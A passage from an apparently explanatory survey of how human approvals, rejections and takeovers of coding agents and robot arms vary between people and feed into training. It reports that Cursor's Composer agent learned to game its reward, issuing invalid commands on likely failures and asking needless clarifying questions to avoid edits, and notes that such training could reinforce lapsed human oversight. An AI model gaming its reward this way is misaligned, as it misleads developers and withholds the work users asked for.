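The curves also pool everyone who signed up after 19 September 2025 and plot behaviour against the number of sessions so far, rather than following a fixed group of users over time. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report must have averaged about five a day, so the right-hand end of each curve contains only very heavy users. Suppose 80% of new users are casual, auto-approve 15% of their sessions and never reach 750, while the other 20% are heavy users who auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the first day. The curve would start at 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20% and end at 40%, although no individual had changed. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each reviewer's later reviews with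 that person's earlier ones.

Anthropic lists other explanations. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people who always wanted it and eventually found the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections. Many interruptions have little to do with danger, so a learner that treated them all as signs of risk would misread many of them. The company's model Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, in 17% they were reacting to a slow, hanging or excessive response, and in 7% they had received enough help to carry on alone.

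Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The pull-request study lacked this kind of outcome data. The higher success rate suggests that improvement in the agent explains at least part of the fall in interventions, though Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

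The way a product asks for a decision also matters. In the August article, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Users may consider a plan more carefully than their hundredth permission request, or they may reject a plan because that is a normal way to revise it. In either case, a developer who estimated a user's strictness from permission requests would get a very different answer from one who used plans.

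In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated check judges each action, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users make fewer routine decisions as a result, so a log that spans the change records them doing two quite different jobs.

### Why people keep approving

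Logs do not record people's reasons, so for *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, 20.6% said they approved by default, and just under half said they read requests carefully.

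Some interviewees had good reason to trust the agent. They paid less attention once it had performed reliably several times, or when it worked in an isolated environment where it could do little harm. Others had stopped reading because the requests all looked alike or there were too many. One interviewee described skipping review with three hours left before a deadline and shipping the code once it seemed to work. A log would show the same click on "allow" in each case. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure.

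Respondents also set different limits. Of the 107, 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights and 23% would never let it delete files. The same person's standards may also vary, since 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people probably overestimate how carefully they read.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that 64.9% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. The gap in trust was slightly smaller among those who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests, but the correlation was only −0.13, and years of reviewing experience made no significant difference.

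### Training on acceptances and rejections

This matters for training because at least one company trains on such signals. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses reinforcement learning to improve the model behind its Tab feature. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor adjusts it according to which suggestions people accept.

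To explain the method, they give a simplified reward: +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p exceeds 25%, so the model should show a suggestion only above that level. The formula for intervening has the same trade-off. With a penalty of 0.25 for an unwanted suggestion and 0.75 for withholding a useful one, it gives a threshold of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

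The reward sets the same 25% acceptance threshold for everyone, but users differ in what they accept. Suppose a demanding programmer accepts a certain kind of suggestion 10% of the time and an easygoing one accepts it 50% of the time. Judged separately, only the easygoing programmer should see it. If the two make equally many requests and the model cannot tell them apart, the pooled rate is 30%, and both see the suggestion. Once the demanding programmer makes more than 62.5% of the requests, the pooled rate falls below 25% and neither sees it. As with the warehouse rota, the outcome depends on who is present most often, so heavy users have more influence. People who press Tab out of habit do too, because an acceptance earns 0.75 whether or not anyone read the suggestion.

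The model may be able to tell some users apart by their code. If demanding programmers write in a recognisable style, training will favour fewer suggestions in code of that style. For a matter of taste like this one, both users probably want that.

The method works only with responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions frequently. Rolling one out and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This keeps the training close to users' current standards, even if those standards drift, but each batch may over-represent whichever part of the world is at work during those hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted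 ones.

An unwanted suggestion briefly distracts the user, whereas an agent that edits files and runs commands can do real damage. Cursor has since applied the approach to such an agent, Composer. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

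Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so the agent began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, the agent put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. This behavior was similar to that of the simulated robot that bounced on the spot to avoid interventions.

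Cursor caught the second problem because its monitoring showed the falling share of edits. A reviewer's lapse is harder to notice. If a tired user leaves a bad edit in place and doesn't complain, the two measures in the live comparison improve just as they would for a good edit, and any reward based on them would favour more such edits. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that training on human feedback could reinforce degraded oversight in a feedback loop. To measure this, a developer would need to know how many of the edits that users left alone were faulty, information the pull-request study also lacks.

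Cursor has described training Tab and Composer on users' responses, but its accounts do not show that anyone trains on the pull-request verdicts that Yu and colleagues studied, or on answers to Claude Code's permission requests. Other companies collect related data. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train its models on the inputs, outputs, code snippets and associated context of people with individual Copilot plans, unless they opted out. Customers with business and enterprise plans are exempt. If people are less careful with personal projects than at work, as many of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were, data from individual plans may reflect a more lenient standard than the same programmers apply in their jobs.

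## Robot arms trained under different operators

Users of a coding agent mostly tell it what they will and won't accept, but people who train robot arms also take over and show the arm what to do instead. Operators can therefore differ both in when they take over and in how well they move the arm.

In one training task from *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm hangs a mug on a rack. The operator has a "leader", a small motorised copy of the arm, which moves in step with the robot while the learned policy is in control. When the operator grips the leader, a touch sensor switches control to the operator, and the robot follows their hand. Half a second after the operator lets go, the policy takes over again and plans its next movements from the new position.

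The system records 30 frames a second and labels each one by whether the policy or the operator was in control. After 25 attempts, the researchers retrain the policy on the original human demonstrations plus all the frames so far in which the operator was in control, and the operator supervises the new version. Like HG-DAgger, the method discards whatever the policy did on its own. In a simulated task with strawberries, a policy trained on all the frames succeeded in only 11% of attempts after four rounds, compared with 93% when the researchers discarded the policy's own frames. In a second simulated task, the two approaches did about equally well (88% and 90%). Training on behaviour that an operator lets pass can be very harmful, though not in every task.

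Across eight tasks, the average success rate rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, and the time operators spent in control per attempt fell by 72% over four rounds. Ai and colleagues tested the policies without any takeovers, so we know that the policies improved. The fall in control time alone would not show this, because operators who had become more lenient could also have produced it, as with the code reviewers.

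### Three operators, three training histories

In a smaller study, three operators with different amounts of experience each supervised the mug task for three rounds of 25 attempts, 225 in all. Ai and colleagues report the cumulative share of time each operator was in control. The last column of the table shows the share for the later rounds alone, calculated from their figures on the assumption that every round lasted equally long.

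| Operator | Round 1 | Rounds 1 to 3 together | Rounds 2 and 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | about 10% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | about 13% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | about 14% |

Operator B began with twice the share of the others and ended up between them. B may have become more lenient or more skilled with the controls, or B's many corrections may have produced a better policy. The shares don't show which explanation is right, because they combine how often an operator takes over with how long each takeover lasts. The mug task takes about 23 seconds, so in the first round B was in control for roughly 8 seconds per attempt and the others for about 4. Those 8 seconds would suggest a lower threshold if they were two ordinary takeovers, but not if they were a single clumsy one.

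Ai and colleagues calculated the shares separately for each operator and refer to the operators' "respective training histories", which implies that each operator's corrections trained a separate policy. They don't report a policy trained on all three operators' corrections or a final success rate for each operator. The study shows that the need for takeovers fell under all three operators, but it doesn't test the effect of pooling their corrections.

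Separate policies also make the operators harder to compare. After the first round, each operator was watching a different robot, and differences between the robots could easily hide differences between the operators. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, where everybody watched the same four recordings, differences between the recordings accounted for roughly four times as much of the variation in timing as the participants' expertise did.

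Each operator supervised a third of the attempts, but the method trains only on takeover frames. The first-round figures suggest that B would have supplied about 52% of those frames if the data had been pooled (34.6 out of 67.1, assuming the attempts were equally long). B's influence would have been just as large if B's high share came from slowness rather than caution.

### Taking over when progress stalls

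*Q-OIL* found that people take over after progress stalls, rather than when the next action is poor. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a reference policy to estimate each state's value, meaning how close it was to success. The pattern held for every participant and task. The novices in the tunnel study also mentioned stalling as a reason to intervene.

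*Q-OIL* turns this finding into a rule:

probability of intervening = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

V is the estimated value, which is 1 at the goal and about 1% lower for each step still to go. The best fit had k = 9, δ = −0.158 and α = 0.6. Because δ is negative, the fitted rule responds to a fall in V, and a robot that merely stands still doesn't trigger it. For example, if the arm drops an object and goes from 51 steps away from success to 82, V falls from 0.60 to 0.44.

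The researchers then tested the rule on data they had not used to fit it. Precision is the share of the rule's predicted interventions that people made, and recall is the share of people's interventions that the rule predicted. The last two columns convert these shares into counts per 1,000 steps, in which people intervened about 84 times.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Interventions predicted | Predicted correctly |
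|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |
| Next action is poor | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |

The progress rule is the best of the three and about twice as precise as guessing, but more than four in five of its predictions are wrong. One reason may be that it uses the same parameters for all participants and tasks, so any difference between people's thresholds counts as error. Fitting a separate δ for each person would show how much of the error comes from these differences.

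The instructions may also have influenced the result. The researchers introduced participants to an intervention protocol before the study, and report that participants stepped in when the robot seemed unsuccessful or was making too little progress. If the protocol told participants to watch for slow progress, the finding partly reflects those instructions.

Still, the study suggests that operators who follow the same rule can appear to have different thresholds. Suppose two operators both take over when the mug has moved less than a centimetre closer to the rack in three seconds. One supervises a policy that tends to freeze 20 centimetres from the rack, and the other supervises one that freezes 2 centimetres away. An analyst who plots takeovers against distance from the rack will conclude that the first operator is much stricter. Before comparing thresholds, the analyst should test which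 of several variables best predicts when each operator takes over.

The choice of variable also affects which learning method looks best. *Q-OIL* ranks six methods by their final success rate with four real supervisors. Training with a simulated supervisor that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking. Results with one that reacted to poor actions favoured HG-DAgger, but results with the real supervisors did not. A developer who tests methods with the wrong kind of simulated supervisor could therefore choose a weaker method.

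### Corrections that come late

An operator who waits for errors to build up often steps in late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) define the threshold as the total error an operator tolerates over a recent period, and assume that it rises with trust and distraction. Late corrections show a robot how to recover from a big mistake but not how to avoid it. A simulated humanoid trained with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a simulated supervisor scored 4,165 with prompt corrections and 3,343 with late ones.

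To address this, the operator afterwards rates how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (the agent had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it was too late to prevent the failure). The algorithm uses these ratings as thresholds when it compares stretches of behaviour. It treats a stretch that led to a takeover as worse than one that didn't only if the first stretch's threshold was at least as high as the second's.

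In the warehouse, the algorithm would treat a stop by the lenient overseer at a risk of 0.6 as evidence of more danger than anything the strict overseer let pass. It would draw no conclusion from comparing a stop by the strict overseer at 0.3 with an action the lenient overseer let pass at 0.5, which is the comparison that misled the learner in the pooled example.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human supervisors on simulated cars. On a motorway, the trained car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning, the earlier method that treats silence as approval. The gains over HG-DAgger were smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and a junction (40% against 45%). When the researchers replaced the operators' ratings on the motorway with thresholds they had set in advance, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%,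 so the ratings contained useful information. But operators might disagree about what counts as a minor mistake, which would make the ratings inconsistent too.

### Tolerating uneven corrections

Operators' movements vary as much as their timing. In the *Q-OIL* data, the robot had about three times as many steps left after an average corrective action as it would have had after the best available action. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. The human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

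The learning method in *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as hints about what to try. The learner receives a small bonus for every step under human control, in addition to the normal reward for completing the task. It keeps two estimates of value:

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + 0.99 × task value of the next state

The task value leaves out the bonus. The policy learns to choose actions with a high optimistic value, and also imitates the corrections slightly.

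With a single estimate, the bonus would spread back to the states before the takeover, and the robot would learn to get into trouble to get help. At a bonus of 0.025 per step, a 20-step correction would be worth about 0.46 at its first step, almost half the reward for completing the task. Using two estimates limits the effect to 0.025 at each step. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus also applies to a smaller share of the training data, so poor corrections should not permanently limit the robot's performance.

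On two tasks with a pair of real robot arms, the method succeeded in 50% of attempts to put a bottle in a backpack and 70% of attempts to pour coffee beans. A comparison method without the bonus succeeded in 0% and 30%. The experiments with several people were all in simulation, where *Q-OIL* did better than the other methods under four supervisors.

The method should also tolerate differences in timing. RLIF would treat the behaviour before an early takeover as bad, but this method does not. It also does not treat behaviour as good just because the operator did not intervene. However, the robot can't reliably learn a limit that is missing from the task reward. If an operator steps in because the arm is swinging too close to a colleague, the learner gets a bonus for the safer movement but no penalty for the swing. The method is therefore better suited to tasks with a measurable result than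 to teaching safety rules.

### A written protocol and its limits

Another way to reduce differences in timing is to tell operators when to step in. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that timing strongly affected training on real robot arms, and wrote a protocol:

1. Complete the first three to five attempts by hand.
2. If the robot then goes badly wrong, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
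3. If it goes badly wrong twice at the same point, take over earlier in the next attempt.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

They concede that it is impractical for operators to follow these steps strictly, and call them a guideline. The wording also leaves the operator to decide what counts as going badly wrong and how much earlier to step in.

Even an operator who followed the protocol perfectly would ignore the same mistake twice and correct it the third time. This is intentional, because the robot needs to explore, and the researchers restrict how far it can move. But a learning method that treats silence as approval would count the first two mistakes as acceptable. A protocol therefore has to suit the learning method, and data collected under one protocol may give misleading results with a method designed for another.

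Zhao and colleagues also had the same operator supervise every learning method within a task. This keeps differences between people out of the comparison, though the operator may still have behaved differently from one training run to the next.

For uneven movements, they rely on their algorithm, SiLRI. It fits a bell curve to the human actions in each state, with an average and a spread σ. When people pick up a decorative knot, they all move in much the same way, so σ is small. When they try to hang it on a small hook, their movements vary and σ is large. The policy is trained to minimise

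[λ × (squared distance from the average human action) − (estimated value of the robot's action)] / (λ + 1)

The weight λ varies from state to state. It rises when the squared distance exceeds a limit of 6σ + 0.1 and falls when the squared distance is below that limit. If the squared distance is 0.5 and σ is 0.05, the limit is 0.4, so λ rises and pulls the robot towards the human action. If σ is 0.2 instead, the limit is 1.3, so λ falls and the robot relies more on its own estimate of what works. In a cabinet-door task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled at around 0.3, so the weight on imitation, λ / (λ + 1), fell from over a half to about a quarter.

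On the knot task, SiLRI reached a 100% success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered its data. In one experiment, a skilled and an unskilled operator each trained the robot to push a T-shaped block. SiLRI averaged about 74% in the last ten minutes, while HG-DAgger reached 63% at the end and its results differed more between the two operators. Each operator trained the robot only once with each method, and the researchers did not combine the two operators' data.

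If they had, σ would also have measured disagreement between the operators, and SiLRI would have imitated them less where they disagreed. That seems sensible for differences in movement. But σ is calculated only from what people do while in control, so it would not change if two operators moved identically but took over at different moments.

### Letting software choose the moment

Developers can also let a program, called a gate, decide when the robot needs help. The gate applies the same rule throughout every shift, but it may still inherit the operators' inconsistency, depending on what it learns from.

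Suppose a developer trains a gate to imitate the moments when people took over, fitting the progress rule to two operators, one who steps in after a small loss of progress and one who waits for a large one. With a single δ, the gate's timing will be consistent but, like the pooled limit in the warehouse, may match neither operator's. Once the gate decides when to request help, the log records only those requests, so the developer stops collecting evidence about when people would have stepped in themselves.

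*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents AIM, a gate that is meant to imitate the timing of human interventions but learns from actions. An expert supervises the first two runs. AIM then learns to score the expert's actions −1 and to score the agent's actions +1 when they differ from the expert's by more than a set margin. Training also spreads these scores to earlier states so that AIM can ask for help before a mistake. It asks when the score is higher than the scores of 95% of the agent's own recorded steps. The designer chose this cutoff, so it does not reflect any operator's threshold.

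In simulated driving, agents trained with AIM reached their destination in 82% of tests, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for a gate based on the agent's uncertainty. Instead of human experts, Cai and colleagues used a neural network with a fixed rule for when to step in, so the experiment can't show what happens when experts are inconsistent.

Disagreements over how to act would probably cause problems under this scoring rule. Suppose half the operators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, and the agent has learned to go left. The operators who go left pull the score of that action towards −1, while those who go right pull it towards +1. If the two groups are equal in number and errors are squared, the main part of the training settles on a score of 0. If scores elsewhere have dropped to nearly −1, the gate will keep triggering requests for help at this obstacle, even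 though both routes are fine and further answers would be just as divided.

Other gates learn from how useful past interventions were. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a robot to request help this way in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. In tests that included a physical robot, the method reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novices without making experts perform worse. An unnecessary takeover by a nervous operator counts against asking for help again, whereas a gate that imitates the timing of interventions would learn to ask.

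*UniIntervene++* also automates most of the help. The gate repeatedly chooses between the learned policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a scripted plan. It learns from the task reward minus fixed penalties for using assistance and for taking a long time. At intervals it withholds assistance to test how well the policy performs alone. On five real tasks, people controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator supervises throughout. Average success was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% under HIL-SERL. Assistance of all kinds still took up 56% of training steps, although in one task the policy's own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

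The costs set by the developer determine how readily this gate helps, much as the cost ratio determines the threshold p* in the first section. The gate does not use the timing of human takeovers as a target, so it can't copy the operators' thresholds directly. Operators still have some influence because they can override the robot for safety. The learner adds their movements to its demonstrations, and an override can cut short a test of the unassisted policy, so a nervous operator could delay the point at which the policy works alone. An inattentive operator may be more dangerous, because the operator has to catch whatever the gate misses, and someone who needs to act in fewer than 1% of steps is in much the same position as the participants in the vigilance experiments.

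## Fitting a model to each robot supervisor and to groups of web-agent users

*Q-OIL* fitted one progress rule to all eight of its operators. If a developer has recorded who made each intervention, they can instead fit an overseer model, which describes when a particular person or kind of person steps in.

### Separate thresholds on a shared scale of risk

In the simplest overseer model, situation i has a risk rᵢ, overseer j has a threshold tⱼ, and the overseer steps in when rᵢ plus some random noise exceeds tⱼ. If the noise follows a bell curve with spread σⱼ, then

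probability that overseer j steps in on situation i = Φ((rᵢ − tⱼ) / σⱼ)

This is the signal detection model from the first section, with a separate threshold and noise level for each person. The risk r is a score here and doesn't have to be a probability. The developer knows only who stepped in and where, and has to estimate the risks, thresholds and noise levels together.

Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, used this formula to combine picture labels from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Here r is how strongly a picture resembles the target, t is how much resemblance an annotator requires before saying yes, and σ is larger for careless or unskilled annotators. Their algorithm holds the picture scores fixed while it adjusts the annotators' thresholds and noise to make the observed labels as probable as possible. It then holds the thresholds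 and noise fixed while it adjusts the picture scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle, usually within 20 rounds.

They compared it with GLAD, a method that accounts for annotators' skill and the difficulty of each picture but not for thresholds. In simulations where thresholds varied widely, GLAD did worse than a majority vote. When annotators looked for ducks in real photographs of waterbirds, GLAD labeled 60.4% of the photographs correctly, the majority vote 68.3%, and the model with thresholds 75.4%. A developer who weights overseers by apparent skill and ignores their thresholds could therefore end up with worse labels than one who simply counts votes.

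The formula contains only the difference rᵢ − tⱼ, so adding 5 to every risk and every threshold leaves its predictions unchanged. Interventions can therefore show that one overseer is stricter than another, but not at what level of risk either of them steps in. Doubling every risk, threshold and spread also changes nothing. Welinder and colleagues fix the zero point and the scale by assuming that pictures without the target have an average score of −1 and pictures with it an average of +1, and by centring the thresholds loosely on zero. These assumptions work for sorting birds, but they can't show that a robot's overseers are all too lenient, because the fit would treat every situation as a little safer instead. Tasks with known answers, discussed later, can supply the missing reference point.

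### Why overseers have to judge some of the same situations

The unknown constant is a bigger problem if overseers never judge the same situations. Suppose one overseer works mornings and steps in on 16% of situations, while another works evenings and steps in on 50%. If σ is 1 for both, the typical morning situation is 1 below the morning overseer's threshold, and the typical evening situation is at the evening overseer's threshold. The morning overseer may be more lenient by 1, the mornings may be safer by 1, or both may be partly true. Data from more shifts would not settle this, because the developer can add one constant to all the morning figures and a different one to all the evening figures without changing the fit.

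Now suppose the developer shows both overseers the same set of recordings, all about equally risky. The morning overseer steps in on 31% of them and the evening overseer on 69%. The recordings therefore lie 0.5 below the morning overseer's threshold and 0.5 above the evening overseer's, so the thresholds differ by 1. That accounts for the whole gap between the shifts, so the mornings were no safer than the evenings.

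Supervisors don't all have to judge every situation. If Ana and Ben share some situations, and Ben and Carla share others, the developer can compare Ana with Carla through Ben. In the waterbird data, according to *OpinionRank* (2021), only 25 of the 53 annotators labelled all 240 photographs, and the rest skipped between 40 and 200. Welinder and colleagues still asked for about 40 labels per photograph, which is more overlap than is usual in robot supervision. In their simulations, with 4 to 20 annotators per photograph, the estimates became more accurate as the number of annotators grew.

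A near miss in a warehouse usually happens once, with one person watching. The three operators who trained robots to hang mugs on a rack had even less overlap in what they saw, because each was soon watching a different policy. Developers can create overlap by showing the same recordings to several people, as Jiang and colleagues did with their tunnel robot.

The model also assumes that everybody ranks situations in the same order. In the waterbird experiment, some annotators picked only ducks, some picked ducks and grebes, and others picked ducks, grebes and geese. Welinder and colleagues handle such differences by giving each picture several scores and letting each annotator weight them differently. They tested the idea on pictures of two classes of invented creatures, telling some annotators that the classes differed in height and others that they differed in colour. The algorithm sorted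 the annotators into the right groups using only their labels. Robot overseers may differ in the same way, with one watching the robot's speed and another its distance from the shelf. On a single scale of risk, both could look erratic even though each is consistent. Extra scores require more data, however, and overseers supply far fewer judgments than paid annotators.

### A safe set for each robot supervisor

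A developer who can calculate the risk of each situation from physics doesn't need shared situations. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach with simulated vehicles. In the simulation's units, the vehicles move at a constant speed of 3 and turn at a rate of at most 1, so their tightest turn is a circle of radius 3.

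The "safe set" contains every position and heading from which the vehicle can still avoid an obstacle. A value V measures how far inside the set the vehicle is. Measured as a distance, V is the smallest clearance the vehicle can still guarantee by turning as hard as it can, and it is zero on the boundary of the safe set. In the general model, the risk is −V, and physics determines where it is zero.

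McPherson and colleagues assume that supervisors carry a similar set in their heads, calculated from their own idea of how sharply the vehicle turns. Supervisors may also want some margin, μ, and they judge the situation with random noise, w. They step in when

V (as the supervisor imagines it) + w ≤ μ

A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how beliefs and margins affect the moment of intervention. Let the obstacle be a circle of radius R, let ρ be the vehicle's turning radius, and let y be how far to one side of the obstacle's centre the vehicle would pass if it kept straight on. Without noise, the supervisor steps in at a distance D from the obstacle's centre, measured along the vehicle's path, where

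D² = (ρ + R + μ)² − (ρ + y)²

The table uses an obstacle of radius 1. "Head-on" means y = 0, and "grazing" means y = 1, where the vehicle would just touch the obstacle's edge.

| Supervisor or rule | Turning radius ρ | R + μ | Distance, head-on | Distance, grazing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | 3 | 1 | 2.65 | 0 |
| Thinks the vehicle turns at 0.75, not 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Knows the vehicle, wants a margin of 0.24 | 3 | 1.24 | 3.00 | 1.41 |
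| Treats the obstacle as twice its size | 3 | 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

A supervisor who underestimates the vehicle and one who wants more room step in at the same distance when the vehicle approaches head-on. Their interventions differ only on a grazing approach, so the developer has to collect interventions from several angles to tell a mistaken belief from a preference.

For a given belief about turning, the best estimate of μ is the average of V over the points where the supervisor stepped in, and the best estimate of the noise is the standard deviation of those values. If a supervisor steps in at values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, μ is estimated as 1.0 and the standard deviation as about 0.14. To estimate the belief, McPherson and colleagues repeat the calculation for a range of turning rates between 0 and 3 and keep the one that makes the interventions most probable. When μ and the noise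 are fitted separately for each rate, this is the rate with the smallest standard deviation. The comparison is fair only if V has the same scale under every candidate belief, because halving all the values would halve the standard deviation without improving the fit.

### What eleven supervisors' safe sets looked like

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29 and analysed data from 11. Participants first drove a vehicle themselves for a minute. They then watched vehicles head towards obstacles and chose when to step in, which produced 440 interventions, or 40 per person on average. In 397 of the 440 cases (90%), people stepped in while the vehicle could still have avoided the obstacle by itself.

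The 11 fitted sets differed considerably. Three were close to the standard set, which McPherson and colleagues had calculated from the vehicle's true abilities. Three were close to a conservative set, calculated as if every obstacle were twice its real size. The other five resembled neither and required early, gradual turns. The study excluded anyone whose fitted set was less cautious than the standard one, so these results leave out the most lenient supervisors.

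In the final phase, participants supervised teams of vehicles crossing a screen with ten obstacles. Each vehicle had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle. Participants had to infer from a vehicle's movement that it had missed an obstacle, then remove the obstacle before the vehicle crashed. They lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, so by the formula from the first section, removal was worthwhile once the vehicle was more likely than not to have missed the obstacle. A removal counted as a false alarm if all the nearby vehicles had already detected the obstacle.

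Vehicles that had detected an obstacle turned away at the boundary of the standard set, the conservative set, or the set fitted to that supervisor. The second column shows how many of the earlier 440 interventions lay inside each set, where such a vehicle would not yet have turned. The model predicts that false alarms will fall in proportion to this number.

| Turning rule | Earlier interventions inside the set | Predicted false alarms, relative to standard | False alarms per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
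|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Fitted | 220 | 55% | 7.31 | 58% |
| Conservative | 115 | 29% | 4.68 | 37% |

The model's predictions were good, which is the best evidence that it captures something real about when people step in. The fitted rule also produced significantly fewer false alarms than the standard one. But the conservative rule, which was the same for everybody and needed no fitting, produced even fewer, though the difference between it and the fitted rule was not statistically significant.

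Supervisors use a vehicle's turn as a signal that it has seen an obstacle. If vehicles that have seen an obstacle always turn before the supervisor starts to worry, a vehicle that drives on must have missed it. A turning rule only has to be more cautious than nearly all supervisors to achieve this, so it doesn't have to match each one's threshold.

The conservative rule gave longer detours than the fitted one for nine of the 11 participants, but McPherson and colleagues do not report how much longer, or how many trips the conservative teams lost. Participants did not prefer the fitted teams to the conservative ones, and they did not trust the fitted teams significantly more than the standard ones. A wide detour matters little on an open screen. In a narrow warehouse aisle, however, a robot that treated every box as twice its size might find no way through, and a fitted rule would then have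 a clearer advantage.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the fitted rule. Vehicles turned at the supervisor's average intervention point, μ, so half of the earlier interventions necessarily lay inside the set. McPherson and colleagues point out that turning at μ + 2σ would avoid over 97% of them but make the turns wider. A fairer test would adjust both rules until they produced equally long detours and then compare false alarms.

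### Four styles of working with a web agent

The risk of clicking the wrong button on a website can't be calculated from physics, so *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes users by how they intervene and doesn't measure the risk of each step. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks with an agent that runs in the browser, which produced a dataset of 400 task records called CowCorpus. The agent used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

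Ten of the tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, were the same for everyone. Participants chose the other ten themselves. Runs averaged 8.7 steps on the shared tasks, of which the user took 1.6, and 7.0 steps on the self-chosen tasks, of which the user took 0.9.

Guo and colleagues count an unbroken stretch of steps by the user as one intervention and calculate four measures for each person. The last column shows their values for an invented ten-step task in which the user takes steps 4, 5 and 10.

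| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions divided by all steps | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Intensity | The user's steps divided by the agent's steps | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average place of the user's steps in the task, where 1 is the end | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0)/3 = 0.63 |
| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1/2 = 0.50 |

They then sorted the users into four groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups people with similar measures. *Takeover* users step in rarely and usually late in the task, and they tend to finish it themselves. *Hands-on* users step in often, take many steps, and pass control back and forth. *Hands-off* users leave nearly everything to the agent. *Collaborative* users make short, selective corrections and hand back control. According to the paper, collaborative users intervene earlier in the task, but according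 to a model card for CowCorpus, they usually intervene later.

K-means always returns as many groups as the analyst requests, so the result isn't evidence that there are four kinds of user. With 20 people, the average group has only five members.

The measures also don't isolate a user's intervention threshold. Intervention frequency depends on how often the agent gets into trouble and how much trouble the user tolerates, and the measures combine shared tasks with tasks that only one person attempted. Even on a shared task, the agent can take a different route each time, and after the first intervention two users are no longer in the same situation. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out some of the worst runs.

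As with Claude Code, many interventions had nothing to do with risk. Participants stepped in to fix errors, break the agent out of a loop, deal with menus and captchas it couldn't handle, and add preferences they had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste.

### General and group-specific predictions

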